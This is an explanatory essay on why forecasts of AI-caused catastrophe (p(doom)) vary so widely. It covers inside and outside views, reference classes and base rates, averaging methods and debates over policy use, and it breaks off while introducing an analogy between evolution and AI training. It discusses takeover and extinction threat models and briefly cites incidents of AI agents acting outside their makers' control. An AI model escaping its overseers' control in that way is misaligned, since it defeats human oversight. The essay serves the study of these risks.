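# How Personal Reference Classes Shape Forecasts of Advanced AI

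## What reference classes are and how far AI risk estimates differ

Researchers, executives and commentators now estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. People in the industry call this risk estimate p(doom). Most forecasters have in mind an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Published estimates range from practically zero to practically 100%. No AI catastrophe of that size has happened, so forecasters have no data on one, and many start instead from something they already know, such as an earlier technology, the history of life or a company they ran. One explanation for the disagreement is that forecasters' work and experience lead them to different starting points.

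On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his p(doom). He answered that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going really, really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Two years earlier, he had put the chance that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). He gave no timeframe for either estimate.

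Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), was more definite. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. His estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet, and he called the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*.

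Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks the risk is near zero. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, though the "zero concerns" in the headline refers to recent incidents in which AI agents acted outside their makers' control. The estimate usually attributed to him, below 0.01%, was circulating by April 2024 and has no clear time horizon. LeCun seems to prefer rankings to percentages. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls any estimate a wild guess and says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

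Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety and security, is at the other end. In 2024 Business Insider reported his figure as 99.9% for human extinction within the next hundred years. In the interview behind that report, however, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman's introduction gives 99.99% "and many more nines", and he asks about the destruction of human civilisation. Yampolskiy asks what the timeframe is, Fridman offers a hundred years, and Yampolskiy replies with an argument rather than a figure.

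Taken at face value, the lowest and highest of these figures differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

### How much of the spread comes from the question

Some of that gap comes from people meaning different things by p(doom), rather than from disagreement about the risk. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for scoring experts' predictions, holds that a forecast needs an objective outcome and a deadline. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recounts this rule and notes that "set a deadline and wait" is not a satisfactory way to find out who was right if the outcome is the death of everyone. The rule still helps in working out what people mean, but most p(doom) figures lack an objective outcome, a deadline or both.

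A person's estimate of AI risk can more than double depending on which outcome it covers. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, put a 20% probability on most humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and 46% on humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Christiano can be presented as a moderate or a pessimist depending on which figure is quoted. Vaguer descriptions of the outcome make estimates even harder to interpret. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a title that uses another researcher's phrase, Benthall (2026) reasonably asks what outcomes would be similarly bad to extinction.

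Definitions and dates also change as other people repeat an estimate. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the probability that AI "destroys humanity", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a society-ending disaster. By September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported the estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It linked to the Axios report, in which Amodei mentions neither extinction nor that time frame. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but gives the deadline as 2030 a few lines later.

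Time horizons matter at least as much. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a dashboard where four leading language models forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. In September 2026, their median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. With the same forecasters and the same definition, the estimate for 2100 was 26 times the estimate for 2030.

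Risk estimates can mislead when they are quoted without their time periods. If the risk is the same in every decade, Hubinger's "more than 10%" over ten years compounds to more than 27% over thirty (1 − 0.9³). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and another pioneer of deep learning, has given 10–20% for extinction within three decades, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. On that assumption, Hubinger is the more worried of the two, although his figure looks lower. Yampolskiy's 99.9% over a century comes to about 50% per decade, which is still far above Hubinger's estimate, but the gap is much smaller than the original figures suggest. The assumption of equal risk is surely wrong in detail, since the language models' own forecasts imply a yearly risk at least twice as high between 2030 and 2050 as before or after.

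Estimates also differ in whether they are conditional and whether they take other people's views into account. Christiano's estimate covers a period that starts only once powerful AI exists, and the 50% estimate that the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave in October 2026 applies only if someone builds superintelligence. A person who thinks superintelligence has an even chance of ever being built would halve Irving's number before comparing it with Hubinger's. Some people report their own impression, while others average in what their colleagues think. In 2024 Hinton did both, putting his personal estimate above 50% and giving 10–20% after allowing for the views of others.

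Differences in definitions and dates explain much of the spread among people who are worried, but the gap between them and LeCun needs another explanation. Hubinger's 10% is a thousand times LeCun's 0.01%. If LeCun's estimate covers a full century and Hubinger's only a decade, matching the horizons would widen the gap.

### Inside and outside views

The vocabulary for that explanation comes from the psychology of forecasting, particularly from an embarrassing episode that Daniel Kahneman recounts in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a high school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, and all fell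 between one and a half and two and a half.

Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could not recall any that had finished in under seven years, or any that had taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how this team compared with the others, Fox said it was slightly below average. The team carried on as before. The book took eight more years, and the schools never used it.

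The team's first forecasts took the inside view, which means they were based on details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which means setting those details aside and looking at what happened in similar cases. Those cases form a reference class, a set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns a new one to estimate how likely an outcome is. The base rate is the share of cases in the class in which the outcome occurred, which was 40% for never finishing.

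Fox already knew the base rate, but his first estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's, and he thought of the other teams only after Kahneman's question. This is a single anecdote, and Kahneman chose to tell it because the outside view turned out to be right. Still, it suggests that a forecast can depend on what the forecaster happens to be thinking about as well as on what the forecaster knows.

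The outside view is hard to apply to AI. Shendruk contrasts extinction estimates with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a hundred years of aviation records, and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The campaign group PauseAI publishes a list that includes the risks of shark attacks and BASE jumping among the p(doom) figures of well-known people. The shark figure is based on counted attacks, but Amodei's figure has no comparable data behind it. A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to widen the reference class until it contains cases that have already happened, and different ways of widening it give different rates.

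The inside view has a problem of its own, which is that its ingredients also have to come from somewhere. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the estimate into four steps. Let p₁ be the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within some period, p₂ that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals are at odds with human flourishing, and p₄ that, if its goals start out right, they go wrong later and it cannot correct them. Then

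p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is set to 0.5, the result is about 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover and bad goals are each set to 0.3, and p₄ stays at 0.5, the result is about 20%. The first forecaster is completely unsure about every input, while the second is sure that the technology is coming and fairly confident that people will stay in charge. Their estimates are nearly identical, so forecasters who agree on p(doom) can still hold very different beliefs. Growiec and Prettner made up these inputs to illustrate the point, and they knew of no study that had asked experts for them. They also remark that history offers no precedents or close analogies from which to infer such values. Anyone who assigns 0.3 to a takeover therefore has to rely on judgement, and people making such judgements tend to fall back on familiar cases.

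LeCun's position may be a mostly inside view. *Munk AI debate*, an essay by an opponent who puts the chance of extinction within fifty years above 10%, traces the disagreement mainly to LeCun's belief that he knows, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient, which would leave him little need for a base rate.

### Comparisons that give no frequency

Much of what people say about AI relies on comparisons, without giving a base rate or a step-by-step model. A comparison, or analogy, is a past or familiar case that someone uses to think about AI, whether or not it yields a base rate. At the Council on Foreign Relations, for example, Amodei said of AI models that "we grow them more than we build them", and likened them to a child's brain developing. This comparison suggests a mechanism in which training produces something its makers did not specify in detail and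 cannot fully predict, but it doesn't show how often that ends badly. A comparison can rest on one case and an explanation of why it went as it did, whereas a reference class needs many cases and a count of their outcomes.

Comparisons can still change an estimate a great deal. Yampolskiy told Fridman that controlling superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine", impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. If the comparison holds, failure is certain and there are no cases to count. He then asked what the chances are of writing the most complex program ever with no bugs on the first try and none for the next hundred years. This second comparison could become a reference class, since one could list large programs and count how many shipped without bugs. The base rate of bugs would be close to 100%.

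Fridman objected that there is "a big leap" from software that does something unintended to software that destroys civilisation. The same list of programs would give a base rate of zero for the second outcome. Yampolskiy answered that the damage scales with what a system is able to do. That may be right, but it is a claim about mechanism, and the number of buggy programs doesn't support it. Even this short exchange mixes arguments from frequency with arguments from mechanism, and a listener could easily mistake support for one as support for the other.

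A personal reference class is a reference class or comparison that a forecaster draws from their own field, work or life. For example, a security researcher used bugs and hacked accounts as comparisons.

### Three links between background, comparison and estimate

Imagine a forecaster called Irene, who supervised banks for twenty years. She says, "I put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 30%. The banks that failed were the ones too complicated for us to understand." At least three different histories could have led her to say this.

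In the first, the selection link, a person's background determines which comparison they use. Because of Irene's career, failed banks come to her mind as readily as bugs do to a programmer's. This doesn't show that the banks led her to the 30%. She may have taken that figure from a survey and used the banks only to illustrate it.

In the second, Irene first guessed 5%, then raised her estimate to 30% after thinking through what happened at those banks. This is the effect link, in which the comparison a person uses changes their estimate. The effect need not depend on her career, because a magazine article about bank failures might have moved her estimate just as far.

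In the third, the rationalisation link, the estimate came first. Irene grew alarmed about AI for some other reason, perhaps because a friend in the industry was frightened, and when somebody asked her why, she looked for a case that fitted. If she had been calm about AI, she could have cited her career just as easily, since most of the banks she supervised never failed.

The histories probably overlap in real people. But the claim that personal background shapes estimates through comparisons needs both of the first two links, from background to comparison and from comparison to estimate. If both links are partial, the chain is weaker than either. Suppose half of bank supervisors use the failed-bank comparison, against a tenth of other people, and using it adds ten percentage points to an estimate. Supervisors' average estimate would then be higher than other people's by (0.5 − 0.1) × 10,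 or four points. That effect would be real but tiny compared with the range from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's.

Each link needs its own kind of evidence. To test selection, someone would have to record which comparisons people from different fields make unprompted. Ideally, these people would have settled on their field before they had any opinion about AI, since some people enter AI safety precisely because they already fear AI. The natural test of the effect link is an experiment that gives people different comparisons at random and then asks them for a probability. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people's estimates determined which comparison they used. A survey cannot rule this out, even if it finds a strong correlation between how worried people are and which cases they cite.

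Rationalisation is the hardest to detect, because it looks like reasoning to the person doing it. People often accuse others of it, as LeCun did when he told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". It is rarer, and more useful, for people to admit to it themselves. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject because he feared the moral duties that a high estimate would bring. He asks whether, if the risk were 30% within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face while doing nothing about it. His account concerns whether to consider the question, which comes before choosing a comparison, so it shows only that a wish about the answer can influence people at that earlier stage. A direct test would ask people for estimates first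 and comparisons afterwards, or persuade them that their favourite comparison fails and see whether their estimates change. If Irene conceded that banks are nothing like AI and still said 30%, that would show her estimate had not been based on the comparison with banks.

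## Why one event has many base rates, and what they give for AI

Suppose Irene, the imaginary bank supervisor, sets aside her feelings about AI and counts bank failures. She supervised 200 banks and 10 of them failed, a base rate of 5%. Twenty of the 200 were too complicated for her to understand, and 6 of those failed, a rate of 30%. Founders still ran 50 of the banks, and 1 of those failed, a rate of 2%. All three rates are correct and come from the same records. If she thinks AI resembles a bank, she can't learn from the records which sort of bank it resembles.

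Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which the English logician John Venn set out in the nineteenth century. Any single thing has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and an outcome can have a different frequency in each. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, later named the problem and proposed, as a rule of thumb, using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works for a car insurer, who can narrow the class from all drivers to young drivers in one city and still have thousands of cases. It helps Irene less, because a complicated bank run by its founder belongs to both of her narrow classes, and she may never have supervised one. The rule fails almost at once for AI, because the class of superhuman AI systems has no past members.

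In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem remains even if we treat a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. He found versions of the problem in most of the rival theories of probability, and thought the others avoid it only by leaving unclear why a probability should guide anyone's decisions. He did think that part of the problem disappears once people accept that every probability is relative to a condition. A bank has one probability of failure given that it is complicated and another given that its founder runs it, and there need not be any further fact about *the* probability of failure. But Irene still has to decide which condition to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree of belief leaves open which objective facts ought to constrain the belief.

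Choosing a reference class is easier for people who make many predictions at once. A lender with a million past loans can test different ways of grouping borrowers and keep the one that predicts repayment best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem across many predictions in this way, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. An AI catastrophe would be an individual case, with no long run of outcomes to test the choice of class against.

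### Six classes for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (May 2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AGI, which he believed was the first attempt to do so. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks.) He estimated the chance of human extinction and the share of humanity's available resources that AI would come to control. His figures for the first fifty years follow.

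| Reference class | Extinction: range | Extinction: weighted mean | Control of resources: weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | 0–67% | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Known extinction threats | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | no estimate |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | no estimate | 20% |
| Past inventions | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 13.7% |
| Current AI systems | 0–0.104% | 0.072% | 30.5% |
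| Product defects | 0.00000002–58.5% | 2.29% | no estimate |

Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got a chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. For AI control of resources, he got 5% to 60%. The second range is much higher, but control by AI need not be bad for people, and he notes that it could in theory increase human potential. He expects existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of power by humans, to lie between the two ranges. His fifty years seem to start when superhuman AI arrives, so the 2070 date fits only if that happens almost immediately. Someone who expects AI like that in 2050, or doubts that it will come at all, would have to lower the figures.

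The base rate for the class of newly intelligent species depends heavily on which species are counted. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans reached them, so if humans are the only members of the class, the base rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions they had caused. Averaging the same losses over eight great ape species gives 6.25%, and averaging them over 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He also included invasive mammals, which bring new abilities into an ecosystem without being especially clever. On islands, each newly introduced mammal that hunts birds raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters did not raise it.

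He then had to decide how thousands of years of human history compare with AI's first fifty years. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI works at the pace of a biological species, in which case nothing like the loss of the megafauna could happen in fifty years. He gave the other half to measuring time in computations, in which case the whole loss could happen. This split halves the figure, and another forecaster could defend almost any other split.

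His known extinction threats included asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, pandemics and a few others, and he left out estimates based purely on judgement. He expects the result to be too low for AI, because an AI with a goal might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. It could also be too high, because researchers have studied how an asteroid could kill everyone, and there is less evidence that AI could.

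Governments and corporations combine many people's thinking, so they are arguably superhuman agents that already exist. Their share of resources depends on how one defines control. Governments employ about 18% of workers in rich countries, but nation-states have 99.9% of the world's people as citizens. Freitas-Groff considered deriving an extinction figure for this class from the disappearance of minority languages, but dropped the idea because much of that disappearance is assimilation.

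He had the least evidence for the class of current AI systems. He took at most a few dozen recorded incidents in which AI systems had killed people and extended various statistical curves to an incident that kills eight billion. A normal curve gives a probability of zero. A Pareto curve, which allows for rare and enormous events, gives up to about 1 in 10,000 per year. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he recommends great scepticism about all of them.

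There is plenty of data on product defects, but the highest base rate is billions of times the lowest. The highest is 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. The lowest is about 2 in 10 billion, the chance that a certain kind of defect kills the person using the product. The recall records are good, but they don't show which kind of defect resembles an AI catastrophe.

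Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and the summary figures contain errors. One of his averages for extinction from current AI, 0.139%, is higher than the stated maximum of 0.104%, apparently because the maximum covers ten years instead of fifty. The 30.5% figure for AI's share of resources is below the stated minimum of 34.3%. Neither error changes the overall results much, because he gives that class little weight.

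### Counting dangerous inventions

The most obvious reference class for AI is earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity. The observed base rate is therefore zero, but zero out of nine should reassure people less than zero out of nine thousand. Freitas-Groff accounted for this with a standard Bayesian method, which starts with a prior (a spread of belief about the rate before looking at any cases) and updates it on each case.

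He chose the prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior. It has a mean of 50% and puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. If k out of n threatening inventions cause extinction, the updated distribution is Beta(0.5 + k, 0.5 + n − k), and its mean is

(0.5 + k) / (n + 1)

With no extinctions, k is 0 and the mean becomes

0.5 / (n + 1)

This gives 50% before any inventions, 25% after one harmless invention, 5% after nine, and about 0.61% after 81.

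The answer now depends on n, which Freitas-Groff estimated in several ways. He went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. His figure of 0.61% implies about 81 of them. Grouping them into distinct categories gave 5.0%, which implies nine. He also used the share of today's emerging technologies that come with a plausible claim of extinction risk to estimate how many past ones would have worried him. That gave 6.3%, which implies about seven.

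Oddly, this method gives a lower estimate for AI to people who can easily imagine past inventions ending the world, because every imagined catastrophe that didn't happen makes n larger. A historian of technology who remembers dozens of old scares could get an estimate one-tenth as high as someone who remembers only nuclear weapons and a few others, even if both use the same formula.

The estimate also depends on the prior. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate as equally likely beforehand and gives 1/(n + 2). This raises the estimate from 0.61% to 1.2% for 81 inventions, and from 5.0% to 9.1% for nine. The historical record rules out too few rates to show which prior is right. If every threatening invention carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would survive nine of them about 1% of the time (0.6⁹). Nine survivals are therefore strong evidence against rates of 40% or more, but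 they barely help to distinguish 5% from 0.005%.

There is also a selection effect. If an earlier invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone who makes this calculation will find that k is 0. Freitas-Groff raises this point about natural threats such as asteroids, but it also applies to inventions. Separately, he suggests treating the inventions figure as something like an upper bound, because it starts from even odds and ignores other evidence, such as humans having already survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

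### How weights create disagreement

A forecaster who takes several classes seriously has to combine them. The simplest way is a weighted average,

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the base rate in class i, wᵢ is the weight that the forecaster gives to that class, and the weights add up to 1.

A conservation biologist and an astronomer could both accept the averages of 6.69% for new species and 0.0054% for known threats but weight them differently. The biologist might think AI is mostly like a new species and give new species a weight of 80% and known threats 20%. Her estimate would be 0.8 × 6.69% + 0.2 × 0.0054%, or 5.35%. The astronomer, who has seen many proposed threats turn out to be remote, might use weights of 5% and 95%. His estimate would be 0.05 × 6.69% + 0.95 × 0.0054%, or 0.34%. Her estimate would be about sixteen times his because of the weights alone.

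Known threats add almost nothing to either sum, so each estimate is practically the weight on species multiplied by 6.69%. To reach the 0.01% usually attributed to LeCun, a forecaster would have to give species a weight of about 0.07%. No choice of weights could reach Hubinger's 10%, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. To reach 10% from these classes, a forecaster would have to use a higher figure from within the species class, such as the 50% for megafauna.

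The averaging method can matter even more than the weights. Freitas-Groff also reports geometric means of the odds, which multiply the classes' odds together instead of adding their probabilities. This gives very small probabilities much more influence. With that method and the same weights, the biologist's estimate would be 1.7% and the astronomer's 0.008%, more than two hundred times apart. His own overall figure for extinction within fifty years, from a single set of classes, is 3.75% by the arithmetic mean and 0.03% by the geometric mean, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

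Freitas-Groff acknowledges that his weights are partly intuitive. He gives the most weight to species, then to known threats, and much less to the rest, and he invites readers to change the weights in his spreadsheet. A person's career could affect their forecast through these weights without anybody making a mistake. The arithmetic shows only that this is possible, though, and a biologist could give species a weight of 5% without contradicting anything she knows about biology.

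### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, objected to this approach long before anyone made such a calculation. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he accepts that the outside view works for everyday planning. In one experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, which was when they remembered finishing similar work. Their best forecast would have been the time they finished before, without further adjustment.

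In Yudkowsky's view, this works for essays because there are many past ones, a new one resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other, and roughly the same forces produced them all. He doubted that any of this held for AI that improves itself. He was answering an argument about whether and how suddenly such AI would transform the world, rather than about the chance of extinction, but people choose reference classes in the same way for both questions.

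A blogger writing as "taw" classed the belief that AI will transform the world with other beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is about to arrive, which supposedly had a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson used a class of sudden accelerations in growth, which contained animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he extrapolated a future economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would pick fundamental changes in how design happens, which has two past members, the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Judging by that class, people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. He called the exchange "reference class tennis". He pointed out that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life, the invention of agriculture or a failed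 prophecy. He preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

Yudkowsky also complained that people used the outside view as a "conversation-halter". Hanson had warned that experts like to show off inside knowledge and would make excuses for why AI was an exception. Yudkowsky thought this warning made any further argument look like vanity. Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and wasn't trying to end the discussion. He described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, and said that what mattered was how well grounded each side's concepts were. He asked Yudkowsky to say clearly what the concepts "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and to look at how others had fared when using them. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to stop debate, but maintained that he had done so in that post.

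Yudkowsky then made a more serious accusation, that in cases like these people search selectively for a reference class that supports "a foregone conclusion". This is the rationalisation link. If he is right, people choose the weights in the formula above last, adjusting them until the answer looks right. His only evidence was the arguments in front of him, and one could easily accuse him of the same thing, since the class he proposed for himself also fitted what he already expected.

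Freitas-Groff responds to both complaints. He thinks a base rate should be a starting point, which people then adjust for whatever other arguments they find convincing. He finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and even a wide range of base rates helps show which estimates are reasonable. Yampolskiy's 99.9% is far outside Freitas-Groff's range, and LeCun's figure is at the very bottom of it. These comparisons matter only to people who accept his list of classes, since a different list would produce a different range.

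His remaining reply is more useful for explaining why people disagree. Once the classes are listed, anyone can see which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his calculation, a forecaster who gives more weight to what humans did to other animals ends up more worried. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of sixteen can then argue about that weight, which is a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone.

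Much of what people call the outside view doesn't use reference classes. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) lists what he had heard people call the outside view in hundreds of conversations, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, averaging several methods and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His rough guess was that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that the other methods were benefiting from the good reputation of reference class forecasting, and recommended that people drop the term and name the method they were using. Someone had told him that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many past cases.

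One reviewer objected that people misuse many good words, and that asking speakers what they mean is enough. Another reader found the two terms helpful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own. Either policy would show whether a forecaster has counted cases or simply finds the idea of AI catastrophe weird.

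### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, a trustworthy model, or personal judgement backed by a track record, and that all three fail for AI.

They place events on a spectrum according to how well past frequencies predict them. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by about 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. Political upheavals are harder to predict, and extinction from AI is harder still. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes because none of these is evidence of whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control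 of it. The objection about possibility doesn't apply to Freitas-Groff's calculation, which estimates what happens once superhuman AI exists. The objection about control does apply, because the loss of the mammoths is evidence about a more capable species that nobody had designed to be safe.

Scientists can model asteroid risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones and using physics to work out the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for technological progress and government. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and the two argue that no track record could show whose judgement to trust on very unlikely events.

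Their thought experiment compares two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. Their forecasts differ only on the small fraction of events with a true probability under ε, and their scores differ only slightly on those. On the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the average gap is about ε². Random noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. At ten forecasts a day, that would take more than 27,000 years. On the Brier score, which averages squared errors, the gap is about ε³, and the number of forecasts needed rises to about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.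 A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars while overestimating one-in-a-million risks by a factor of ten thousand.

If evidence can't correct the estimates, something else must be shaping them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people held when they joined the forecasting community, and that worried people are more likely to join. If so, personal background could strongly affect forecasts, as much by influencing who takes up forecasting as by influencing which comparisons they choose.

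Their conclusion is limited to public policy. They don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they hold that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. They favour policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it, and that policies ought to hold up if the risk is high as well. The essay's answer, in a note, is that the burden of proof falls on those who want the restrictions. That is a view about political legitimacy and doesn't affect how large the risk is.

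Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who is very worried about AI, gave a more sympathetic reply. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, May 2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are good evidence. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons scientific consensus took about another eighty years. She would still keep the rules, because she expects that loosening them would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation. But she disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk itself, and thinks these cautious norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI.

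Cotra's example of the problem is an experiment by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced software developers down. When her colleagues tried to study tools from late 2025, developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI. She hopes that research on AI can speed up along with AI itself, and that scientists will agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time. She argues that an estimate can be speculative and still be right, as Arrhenius's was, but she doesn't claim that today's probabilities meet the standard Narayanan and Kapoor set. We also can't tell from Arrhenius's example how many other speculative estimates of his time were wrong.

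### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes keeping numerical estimates but giving more of them. He starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have stars, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability for rolling a star. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so what he calls Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents ignorance about the unseen sides.

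For AI, he would ask experts to report how certain they are of catastrophe (C), how certain they are of no catastrophe (N) and how much they don't know (I), with the three adding up to 1. Belief is C and Plausibility is 1 − N. He converts these into an ordinary probability with C/(C + N), which gives back 1/3 for the die.

Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical camp put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, a concerned camp put it at 25%, and each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The sceptics could hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, and the concerned camp could hold C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Their probabilities would then differ by a factor of 250, although they would agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe (C) and disagree only about the evidence against it (N) and how much they didn't know (I). Lohn doesn't think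 this is what happened, since the camps' stated reasons suggest that they also differed on the evidence for catastrophe.

The example depends heavily on his conversion formula, which ignores I. Splitting the unknown part evenly between the two outcomes would turn the same beliefs into probabilities of about 25% and 50%, removing most of the disagreement. Combining experts' assessments is just as sensitive to assumptions. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's assessment is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. He acknowledges that such results are a shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something unknowable.

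The method does show how little we can conclude from a base rate when the reference class may be the wrong one. In one of his illustrations, Lohn treats an expert as only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. If we treat the species class the same way, its base rate of 6.69% becomes a Belief of 2% and a Plausibility of 72%. For known threats, 0.0054% becomes a Belief of 0.0016% and a Plausibility of 70%. The base rates and the Beliefs each differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but the Plausibilities are almost the same.

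## Comparisons with evolution, other species and children

New species had the highest average extinction figure of Freitas-Groff's six reference classes, but most people who compare AI with living things use a single case rather than a count of species. They use human evolution or the raising of a child, for example, to explain why AI might turn out badly or well. Such a case is informative if the same causes operate in AI, so most disputes about these comparisons are about causes.

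### Evolution as a training process

Evolution is central to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The comparison starts with gradient descent, the procedure companies use to make AI models. It runs a model on examples, measures how far the output is from what the trainers wanted, and slightly adjusts each of the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. Programmers don't write the resulting behaviour and mostly can't work it out from the numbers.

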